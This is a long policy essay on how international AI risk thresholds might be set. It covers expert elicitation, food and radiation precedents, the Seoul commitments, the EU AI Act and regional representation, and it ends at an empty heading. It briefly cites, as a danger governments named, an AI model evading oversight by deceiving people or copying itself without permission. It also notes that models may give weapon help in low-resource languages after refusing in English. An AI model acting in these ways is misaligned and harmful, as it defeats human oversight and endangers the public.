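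Some disagreements come from mistakes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi study in which one expert seems to have overlooked the starting value and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate no matter how difficult the hacking tasks the AI could complete. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, than about probabilities. Organisers can ask experts to check answers like these.

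*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and covers AI risks in general. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, in three rounds in late 2025. It defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Even with pragmatic safeguards, they gave every risk a chance above 5%.

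For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. For races between AI developers or states, it was 16.6%, with an interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. These intervals show how precisely the study measured the average, not how far apart the experts were. If half of 272 experts had answered 1% and the other half 42%, the average would also be 21.5%, and the interval would be narrower, at about 19% to 24%. A regulator would want to know about such a split, and other researchers can look for one in the data that Saeri and colleagues have published.

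These percentages are not directly comparable with a risk threshold. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what experts believe, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The definition of catastrophe also covers very different harms, so one expert may have imagined a pandemic and another an expensive cyberattack. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, or 100 times the study's financial limit.

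The answers are also hard to believe when taken together. If the 24 risks were independent, the answers would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts did not necessarily believe the chance was that high. But a panel that asks about risks one at a time should also ask about the total, so that experts can see whether their separate answers are consistent.

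*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the experts with language models, which act as both the panellists and the mediator. Organisers can repeat the exercise with one piece of evidence removed and see how the estimate changes, which is difficult with human panellists because they remember the first attempt. But if one model plays several experts, they could all make the same error and appear to have reached a consensus.

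### Two averages of the same five estimates

After the last round, someone has to combine the estimates. The arithmetic mean of the five estimates in the example is their sum divided by five:

(0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.0022, or about 1 in 450.

The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five estimates, is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the same estimates would lead the regulator to require further safeguards if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used the geometric mean.

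The two averages also respond differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer. The median, or middle estimate, does not change.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original five | 1 in 450 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| E says 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A says 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million | 1 in 450 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

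Expert E's estimate accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean, so one alarmist could push a safe model over the threshold. An expert who is sure that nothing can go wrong can pull the geometric mean down a long way, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

The arithmetic mean is better justified than the geometric mean for most risk thresholds. If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of an attack is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean better shows where opinion is centred, but a regulator trying to limit expected deaths needs to account for the possibility that E is right. *Scalable Delphi* likewise treats the choice of summary as dependent on how people will use the estimate. A panel should choose its rule before it sees the estimates, because afterwards everyone will know which result each rule gives.

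Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. They give a range for each answer, such as one they are 90% sure contains the true value. An expert scores higher if the true values fall inside the ranges about as often as the expert said they would, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. The organisers turn the scores into weights, and an expert whose ranges are too unreliable can get a weight of zero.

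This could reverse the result in the example, putting the model below the threshold. With equal weights, each expert counts for 20%. If E did badly on the test questions and counted for only 5%, with the others sharing the rest equally, the arithmetic mean would fall from 1 in 450 to about 1 in 1,300.

Weighting experts' opinions by their test performance makes sense when the test resembles the real question. Such a test is hard to write for AI catastrophes because there are no past catastrophes to ask about. Organisers could ask experts to predict next year's cybercrime losses or a new model's score on a biology test, but experts who predict these well may be no better at judging an unprecedented attack. An international panel would also have to explain to a government why the opinion of an expert from that country received no weight.

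### Choosing a procedure for a threshold

| Procedure | Minority warnings | Speed | Political acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus among experts | Often softened or left out | Three months for the UN Panel's first report | Helped by agreement across rival countries, but governments remain free to reject the findings |
| Line-by-line government approval | Governments can weaken them | One or two weeks for approval, after years of drafting | Strong, because governments have agreed to the wording |
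| Chair decides | Advisers can add them as footnotes | Disputes end when the chair decides | Depends on trust in the chair |
| Expert elicitation | Easy to give anonymously, but an average can hide them | At least five months from survey to publication for Saeri and colleagues | Governments can dispute the choice of experts or the formula |

A panel could combine these procedures. It could first run a Delphi study and publish every expert's estimate without names. It should include the first-round estimates, because some people move towards the group when they see its answers, even if nobody has given them a good reason to. The members or the chair could then explain in writing why the estimates differ. E's warning would still be published as a number, even if most of the panel thought it was wrong.

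The UN Panel could probably publish a range of estimates within its mandate, since this would document disagreement without recommending a limit. It could report that the five experts' average is either 1 in 450 or 1 in 10,000, depending on the averaging method, and explain the case for each method. Governments could agree on the method before the study began, when none of them knew whether it would produce a high or low estimate.

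## Who can turn expert advice into an adopted threshold

Someone with authority has to choose a limit, and someone has to write it into law and enforce it, because even a well-explained range of estimates is not binding. Food safety and radiation protection have had international procedures for this for more than 60 years. In both, independent scientists advise, governments agree on an international standard, and each country decides whether to apply it. In AI, scientists advise and companies set their own limits, with very little formal process connecting the two.

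### How a food limit becomes law

Farmers in some countries give cattle and pigs drugs that make them grow faster or leaner, and traces of the drugs remain in the meat. Two UN agencies convene a group of independent scientists, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, to assess how much of a drug people can safely consume and propose a residue limit. A committee of government delegates considers the proposal and makes a recommendation to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, where member governments adopt or reject the limit. National regulators then decide whether to apply it.

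In its principles for analysing risk, the Codex Alimentarius Commission calls for a "functional separation" between assessing a risk and managing it, to protect the science, prevent confusion over who does what and reduce conflicts of interest. Assessors and managers still talk to each other. Under the Commission's *Draft Risk Analysis Principles*, governments that need more scientific guidance before they decide can send the experts a more specific question.

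Most consultation takes place between the experts' assessment and the final decision. In Codex's eight-step procedure, governments and observer organisations, including trade associations and consumer groups, comment on a draft at Steps 3 and 6, and the Commission can adopt the final standard at Step 8. The public has no direct part, although governments can consult their citizens before commenting.

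This procedure runs smoothly for most chemicals, but it stalled over ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. The expert committee found that residues at the proposed limits would not harm human health, but governments argued for several years before voting in July 2012. According to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012), they adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. The limit for muscle was 10 micrograms per kilogram.

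The dispute was partly about facts, since the European Food Safety Authority had argued in 2009 that a study of only six volunteers was too weak a basis for a safe intake. But many opponents also objected to giving animals drugs just to make them grow, an objection no study of residues could answer. The Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012) explains that the EU has banned growth promoters, and imports of meat from animals treated with them, since 1996. China, India and Russia also opposed the limits.

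Zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, took even longer. The USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that governments had put it on the list for expert assessment. Ten years later, a majority voted the limits through Step 5 but refused to change the rules so that the limits could go straight to Step 8 (Codex Alimentarius (2022)). Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines; other standards debated* (2023) lists the EU, Britain, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China among the opponents, and the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe among the supporters. Governments adopted the limits by vote on 28 November 2023 (Codex Alimentarius (2023)), 11 years after asking for the assessment. The American delegation called this a vote to "respect and defend the scientific basis" of Codex decisions (USDA (2023)), though a government could accept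 the science and still not want the drug.

Codex limits are voluntary, and countries can decline to put them into law (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). Governments still fight over them because they are a benchmark under World Trade Organization rules, so a country that blocks imports under a stricter limit may have to justify it scientifically. Nothing similar supports a voluntary threshold for AI, so a government that ignored one would risk little beyond criticism.

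Codex also has a rule that the Commission should not write a standard when there is evidence of a risk but the data are insufficient, though it can consider a related text such as a code of practice. If the same rule applied to AI, governments would probably not adopt a numerical threshold for AI-assisted biological attacks for years.

### How a radiation limit becomes law

In radiation protection, a UN committee reviews the evidence on how radiation harms people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a non-governmental body of scientists founded in 1928, uses this evidence to recommend dose limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws on the recommendations when it writes safety standards, and national regulators adapt those standards to their own law.

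The ICRP publishes drafts for anyone to comment on, and it held two rounds of public consultation before issuing its current general recommendations in 2007. The IAEA sends its draft standards to member states for comment before its board approves them. People outside government can therefore comment while the scientists are still choosing the number, earlier than most of them get a say in AI policy.

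This chain tends to stall at the last step, when countries have to change their laws. In 1990 the ICRP concluded, partly from new data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that radiation causes more cancer than it had estimated. It cut the dose limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20 a year over five years. By 1996 the IAEA and the EU had adopted the lower limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered adopting it too, but decided in 2012 to keep the limit at 50.

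Countries can differ in this way because many IAEA standards are not binding and, as Behrens and Özcan explain, leave detailed thresholds to national authorities. The harm was limited in this case because any extra dose went mainly to workers in the United States, but a loose national limit on AI models could endanger people in every country.

The ICRP is influential even though it chooses its own members, has no legal power over any government, and makes recommendations that involve a judgement about how much cancer risk a worker should accept. It has had almost a century to earn trust, and the IAEA and national regulators turn its advice into standards and rules. A new panel on AI would have neither that history nor established bodies to act on its advice.

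| Act | Food residues | Radiation | AI, after the Seoul summit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the risk | Joint expert committee | UN committee on atomic radiation, ICRP | Safety Report, later also the UN Panel |
| Recommend a limit | Joint expert committee, then a committee of governments | ICRP | No body with a standing mandate |
| Adopt an international standard | Codex Alimentarius Commission | IAEA board | No agreed procedure |
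| Make it binding | National regulators | National regulators | The EU, for training compute; elsewhere mostly company policies |

### What governments promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They acknowledged that governments have a role in identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They planned to do this with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit in February 2025.

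A government could keep this promise without proposing or adopting a numerical threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) presented the statement as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not promised that every country would use the same ones.

They did agree on much of what a threshold should take into account. They named two dangers: a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also listed factors that might affect the risk, including the model's abilities and tendencies, its safeguards, how people might misuse it and how widely it would spread. These criteria cover more than a model's abilities, so they would have suited a risk threshold as well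 as a capability threshold.

But the ministers who signed in Seoul had a deadline nine months away and did not appoint anyone to write the proposals or agree on a rule for settling disagreements. The next host was also free to choose another agenda. Codex, by contrast, has an expert committee, a schedule for comments and a vote.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made firmer promises the day before the ministers met. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 of them agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China, a country whose government did not sign the ministers' statement.

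Each company would set the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would take input from trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate", so it could decide whom to consult and whether to follow their advice.

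The experts the British government quoted welcomed the commitments for different reasons. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor then at the University of Toronto, liked that they could adapt as the technology changed. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds that work across companies and countries. Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany the commitments. More organisations signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

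### How the pledge faded

The OECD and the UK's AI institute followed up on the ministers' pledge at a two-hour session near Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit's main meeting. In its agenda, the OECD mentioned the Seoul ambition and said it hoped the session would help build international consensus. One panel discussed whether thresholds are useful, and another how companies and governments set them.

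The participants did not propose a threshold, although the ministers had wanted proposals by then. Several speakers pointed out how hard it is to translate between a limit on risk and a limit on capability. The OECD's account of the session ends with open questions, including what good governance of thresholds would look like and what should happen when a model crosses one, and gives an email address for anyone working on the answers.

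Governments had a proposal from CFG, the think tank that published Behrens and Özcan's comparison of industries. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* proposed that the countries meeting in Paris adopt interim thresholds based on abilities such as helping to make biological agents, self-replication and a model's ability to alter its own code, together with a limit on training compute. Future summits would revise the thresholds. Each country would also commit in Paris to creating a regulator by the end of 2025 to apply them.

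CFG argued that food and radiation experts often rely on consensus when experimental data are limited. This is true of their advice, but Codex's principles require more caution when basing a standard on limited evidence. The proposal was still workable because the thresholds would have been qualitative and temporary. The Paris declaration noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits but did not include a threshold.

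A year later in New Delhi, governments left the pledge out of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which mentions neither thresholds nor frontier AI. They recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and used the word "voluntary" ten times. At least 25 of the 27 countries that had signed the Seoul statement endorsed the declaration, as did the EU. The other two, Nigeria and Türkiye, are not on the list of endorsers.

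Companies also promised less than before, agreeing to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to test models in more languages and settings. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the US think tank IAPS, calls this a retreat from Seoul, where companies had promised to define an intolerable level of risk and to stop if they could not stay below it. It also finds that several companies had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

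No government formally withdrew from the Seoul pledge, but nobody was responsible for it once Britain and South Korea had stopped hosting. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promises to track what signatories agreed at each summit and how far they have carried it out. This is useful work that the governments did not assign to anyone.

The politics had also changed. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Perrigo (2026) quotes White House official Michael Kratsios, who said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that other countries have little leverage because nearly all frontier development happens in the United States, with some in China. A better procedure would not have overcome these obstacles, but it might have left a written proposal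 for a more willing government to take up.

### Why the UN Panel cannot fill the gap

The UN Panel has a secretariat, a three-year term and members from every region, so it might look like a natural successor to the Seoul process, but it depends heavily on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish. The UN General Assembly asked it to synthesise and analyse *existing* research, which does not suggest that it will run its own trials of what models can do. If nobody has tested whether a new model helps novices grow a pathogen, the Panel can point out the gap but has no laboratory to run the test.

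The Panel's reports must be non-prescriptive, and the United Nations states that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The Panel presents its annual report to the Dialogue and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can respond in either forum, but they don't have to make a decision on the report.

The food experts have much more freedom than the UN Panel. They can recommend an actual residue limit because governments asked for one and kept the right to refuse it. Governments could refuse a limit on AI risk just as easily, but the Panel would appear to exceed its mandate if it recommended one.

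Conditional findings would be safer for the Panel. It could report how much the yearly risk would rise, under stated assumptions, if a model raised novices' success at one step of an attack by five, ten or 20 percentage points. This would give governments a range of possible thresholds and the estimated consequences of each, without recommending one. The Panel could publish these findings in a thematic brief, which its mandate already allows, without waiting for the next annual report.

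The General Assembly could improve the Panel's mandate in its 2027 review without giving the Panel any regulatory power. For example, it could let governments send the Panel specific questions, as they do in the food system, which would make the answers more useful for setting a threshold. But governments would still need a forum to adopt one, and the Panel's scope would still exclude military AI, which includes some of the most dangerous systems.

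### The EU's threshold has legal force

The European Union has come closest to a complete process for turning expert advice into an enforceable threshold, though only for its own market. Its legislators set a threshold of 10^25 training operations in the 2024 AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

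A developer whose model exceeds the computing power threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. Crossing the threshold triggers scrutiny, as many researchers had recommended, but does not by itself prevent a model's release.

The Commission can also change the figure without asking legislators for a new Act, by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation for updating specified details of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. Officials can therefore handle technical changes while elected politicians keep a veto, which seems sensible for a figure that may go out of date quickly.

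The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to set out the facts and its reasons in the alert. Alerts can cover models that fall below the compute threshold. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations falls just below it, but better training methods might make that model more dangerous than an older one above the threshold.

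After an alert, the Commission informs the board of member states and may demand documents, test the model or require changes. It can also classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. But an alert does not force the Commission to act, and the panel cannot change the threshold. The panel's role is similar to that of the food experts, but the panel advises a regulator with direct power over companies.

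The EU has so far left out of this chain the most important part of a risk threshold, which is deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Act uses an easily measured number to determine which developers must assess their risks, but under the voluntary Code of Practice the companies still make the harder judgement of what risk to accept.

### The thresholds now applied to frontier models

Most of the capability thresholds that affect decisions about frontier models are in documents that companies wrote for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that the policies it compares share a basic structure. Developers test whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, increase security and restrictions on use if it is, and set conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards are inadequate.

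A government adopting a Codex limit can first read the toxicologists' assessment, but companies explain much less about where their thresholds come from. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and that another developer attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" but gave few details.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. The April 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days after the announcement. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September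 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI defined the threshold, determined that Astra met it, and decided which safeguards were enough for release. Because of the threshold, OpenAI publicly declared its new product dangerous and restricted access to the most powerful features. But nobody outside the company had to approve the threshold or agree that the restrictions were sufficient.

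A company can change the consequences of crossing a threshold, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the new policy dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). The policy took effect on 24 February, less than a week after governments met in New Delhi.

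Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its threshold. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic may have been right that pausing alone would let a less careful company take the lead. But the governments that had secured the promise could not require Anthropic to explain the change to them, let alone reverse it.

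Some governments have started to attach legal duties to thresholds that companies write. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Developers still choose their thresholds and can loosen them, but a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

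### Should companies set the thresholds?

Companies know their own models best. They can test a model during training, months before outsiders see it, and they know which safeguards work in practice. They can also rewrite a threshold in weeks. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, in February 2026 OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Astra reached Critical about seven months later, too soon for an international procedure that took 11 years to deal with one cattle drug.

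Company thresholds can also become a basis for regulation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, argued when the Seoul commitments came out that they lay a foundation for domestic laws. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A regulator with several published frameworks can compare what has worked instead of guessing at a legal limit, which might be difficult to remove if poorly chosen.

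The case against letting companies set thresholds is stronger when the question is how much risk is acceptable. A company receives most of the profit from releasing a model but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so even one that wants to be careful can set a looser limit than the people at risk would choose. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues evidently shared this concern, since they rated leaving the job to companies alone below every other option.

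Competition makes the problem worse. Anthropic's rewrite suggests that even a company with a reputation for caution may find a strict threshold too hard to keep if its rivals do not have one. A regulator can remove much of that pressure by applying the same limit to every company it regulates. A responsible company could welcome a government threshold for this reason, because it could then stop without losing its place to a competitor in the same country.

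Behrens and Özcan compared four other industries (nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation) and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, while companies have to demonstrate that their products meet it. Companies have a large role in measuring the risk because they know far more about their products than regulators do, but this knowledge doesn't give them the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

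The same split would work for AI. Governments would adopt a risk threshold, and each company would propose capability thresholds, with evidence that these keep risk below the government's threshold. An outside body would check the evidence. The company could change its tests as models changed, but it would need the regulator's consent to accept more risk. The main obstacle is that estimates of AI risk are still too poor for a regulator to apply a numerical limit with much confidence.

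For now, a government could start with the thresholds companies have already published and forbid companies to loosen them without approval. This would need little new science and would prevent a company from abandoning a limit just as its model reached it. But it would restrict companies with strict thresholds more than those with vague ones or none, which would give companies a reason to promise as little as possible before the rule took effect. To avoid this, the government would have to set a minimum standard for all companies, even if the first version only described a capability in words, like the thresholds ministers hoped to identify after the Seoul summit.

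## How to include all world regions

If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic, the disease would spread to countries that had no say in how much risk the model's developer could take. The United States, China and the European Union can each adopt a threshold for the companies they regulate, but about three-quarters of the world's people live elsewhere. International panels could give those people a voice, both when experts assess the risk and when someone decides how much of it to accept.

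### Counting the seats

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups, which it uses to share out posts. The table counts the nationalities on the UN's list of UN Panel members, and the countries that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list as nominating an adviser to the Safety Report.

| Regional group | Share of world population | Share of UN member states | UN Panel members | Safety Report national advisers |
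| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 19% | 28% | 8 (20%) | 3 (10%) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 57% | 28% | 10 (25%) | 9 (31%) |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 12% | 3 (8%) | 1 (3%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% | 17% | 4 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| Western Europe and others | 12% | 15% | 15 (38%) | 13 (45%) |

The "others" in the last group include Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel. For UN elections, the group also includes Türkiye and the United States.

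By population, Asia and the Pacific is the most under-represented group on the UN Panel, with one member for every 476 million people, compared with one for every 64 million in the Western group. Part of the gap comes from the rule that no more than two members may share a nationality. If seats matched population, India and China would have about 14 of the 40, but the rule limits them to four in total, and they have three. Indonesia and Bangladesh, with more than 450 million people between them, have no members.

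By number of countries, Asia and the Pacific has nearly its full share, and Latin America and the Caribbean is the most underrepresented. The Western group has at least two and a half times its share on either measure.

Africa has a much smaller share of the Safety Report's advisers than of the UN Panel's members. Only countries that the British government invited to Bletchley may nominate an adviser, so 164 of the UN's 193 members have no adviser of their own.

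Population is the better measure when a group decides how much risk is acceptable, because everyone exposed to a danger has an equal claim to be heard. The number of countries matters more when governments have to adopt and enforce a threshold. Neither measure shows who would be best at estimating the chance of an attack.

### Where members work

An expert's nationality can differ from where they work. At least seven of the UN Panel's 25 members from outside the Western group work mainly in North America or Western Europe. Four of them are African: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. The Western group has at least 22 of the 40 seats, or 55%, when members are counted by workplace.

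The limit of two members per nationality does little to prevent this. Only two members are American nationals, but at least seven have their main post in the United States.

Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* claims that more than two-thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold dual nationality. The UN's list gives only one nationality for each person, so it can't confirm this. The Western and Eastern European members, plus those from Japan and South Korea, total 20. For the claim to be true, at least seven of the others would need a second nationality from the Global North.

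An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that members' identities involve far more than where they come from and where they are based. Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. A scientist abroad may also find it easier to criticise the government at home. But someone who has worked in New Jersey for years may know less about how a hospital in Dakar would cope with an outbreak, and would not depend on that hospital. The UN could help readers judge regional representation by publishing regional totals for both nationality and workplace.

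For the Safety Report, by contrast, most national advisers on the UK government's July 2025 list worked in the country that nominated them. Kenya, for instance, nominated a deputy director from its ICT ministry. These advisers know local conditions, but many also work for the government that nominated them.

### Computing power and expertise

Seats on a panel are easier to redistribute than the ability to build and test models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15% and all other countries together have 10%, according to the July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models.

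The Panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. It cites a 2025 UN trade and development report that counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, with no part in major discussions of AI governance. Many of these countries have probably since attended the two-day UN Dialogue in Geneva, but attending does not give a government the expertise to test models.

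A government without its own testers cannot tell whether companies are respecting a threshold, even one it voted for. Suppose governments agree that a model needs further safeguards if it raises novices' success at growing a pathogen by more than five percentage points, and a company reports a rise of four. A government that cannot test the model itself can only trust the company or another government.

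### Reserving seats

A quota guarantees each region a set number of seats before anyone considers individual candidates. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, reserves five seats for each UN region in the 25-member group that oversees its scientific work. The same rule would give each region eight seats on a 40-member panel, but that would mean one seat for every 41 million people in Eastern Europe and one for every 595 million in Asia and the Pacific.

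The UN Human Rights Council gives larger regional groups more seats. On a panel of 40, its formula would give Africa and Asia 11 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, the Western group six and Eastern Europe five. The Western group would lose nine of its current 15 members.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has increased the share of its authors from developing countries and economies in transition without fixed quotas. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses among them with regional balance in mind. The share was 37% for the fifth assessment, 44% for the sixth and 51% for the seventh, whose authors the IPCC chose in 2025. It rose 14 points in about 15 years but is still low, because these countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people.

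As a compromise, the UN Panel could guarantee each region six seats and leave ten open to any region. That would add two members from Latin America and the Caribbean and three from Eastern Europe, though it would not correct the shortage of Asian members. ECNL and Global Partners Digital asked the UN to publish in advance how many members it intends to have from each region. The UN could do this even without a quota, and outsiders could then compare the plan with the actual membership.

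### Pairing chairs

The UN General Assembly requires the UN Panel to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Members chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The IPCC's working groups also have two co-chairs each.

Pairing co-chairs is easy and guarantees that someone from a developing country helps to run meetings and present the findings. When the UN Panel released its report, its two co-chairs warned that "the sovereignty of most nations is at stake", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. They complained that a handful of companies and governments were making the most consequential decisions. However, a chair from a small, dependent country might raise this concern without a pairing rule, and Bengio, the other co-chair, also signed the message.

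Co-chairs can have very different resources. At the IPCC, the government of the co-chair from the richer country has usually paid for most of a working group's support staff and hosted them. The UN Panel avoids some of this imbalance because both co-chairs rely on one UN secretariat, whose drafting staff answer to the Panel on content.

### Paying for time and travel

Codex, the UN food standards body, has the longest relevant experience of paying for people to take part. From 2004 to 2015, its trust fund paid for more than 2,000 people from developing and transition countries to attend meetings. Such support could change the result of a close vote on a limit. For example, two more opposing delegations would have tied the vote on ractopamine.

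Delegates who get no help preparing at home may still have little to say. Codex's second fund, which began in 2016, therefore gives countries grants over several years to build up the national offices that study proposals and consult farmers, companies and consumers. The attendance figures show that funding brings more delegates to meetings, but not how often those delegates change the text.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than travel for the UN Panel, because nearly all of its 60 or more meetings were virtual. A member who joined a third of them, for two hours each, would have given 40 unpaid hours, not counting reading and writing. Paying 20 members from poorer countries $50,000 a year each would cost $1 million, far less than Switzerland expects to spend on the next AI summit.

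The Panel's listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, all of which are rich countries or based in one. A member whose salary came from one of them might hesitate to offend it. A common fund with several donors would reduce that risk. Rotating the meeting times would cost nothing and make it easier for members in distant time zones to take part. For much of the year, 9 a.m. in New York is 10 p.m. in Tokyo.

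### Translating reports and tests

In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. A scientist in Cairo or Lima could read the conclusions in Arabic or Spanish, but would need English or French to check the evidence.

Machine translation would be a cheap way to fill the gaps, but it is still risky for some languages. The Panel's report gives an example from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A system translated "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" as "You have been given intravenous insecticides". A similar mistake could change "tolerable" to "acceptable" in a panel's description of a risk, so a person should check at least the definitions and numbers in any threshold.

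The language of a test can also affect its result. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A model could pass a test by refusing to help with a weapon in English, then provide that help in another language. An attacker anywhere could exploit this with a translation tool, so testing in more languages protects English speakers too.

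No figures seem to exist on how much translation alone increases participation in expert panels, but it is hard to see how people could comment usefully on a text they cannot read.

### Holding regional hearings

At a regional hearing, a panel or its staff asks local scientists, officials and residents about dangers that the main group may have missed. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI consulted more than 2,000 people from all regions for its 2024 report. The UN Panel plans wider consultations, but its report names no locations. The UN Dialogue's host cities, Geneva and New York, are both in the Western group and among the world's most expensive.

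Hearings can produce useful facts. The Panel points out that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, so safeguards designed for American bank customers could miss it. Someone at a hearing in Nairobi could explain how such scams work and how quickly the money disappears.

Hearings can also help with the value judgement if organisers invite people beyond the usual experts. In 2021, the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 points on a map, and local groups recruited one person for each. The participants came from 49 countries and met online with interpreters. A similar assembly could recommend a limit on AI risk. It would be much closer to a sample of humanity than any current panel, though 100 people cannot represent every country, and the local groups' choices could introduce bias.

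### Sharing tests and training

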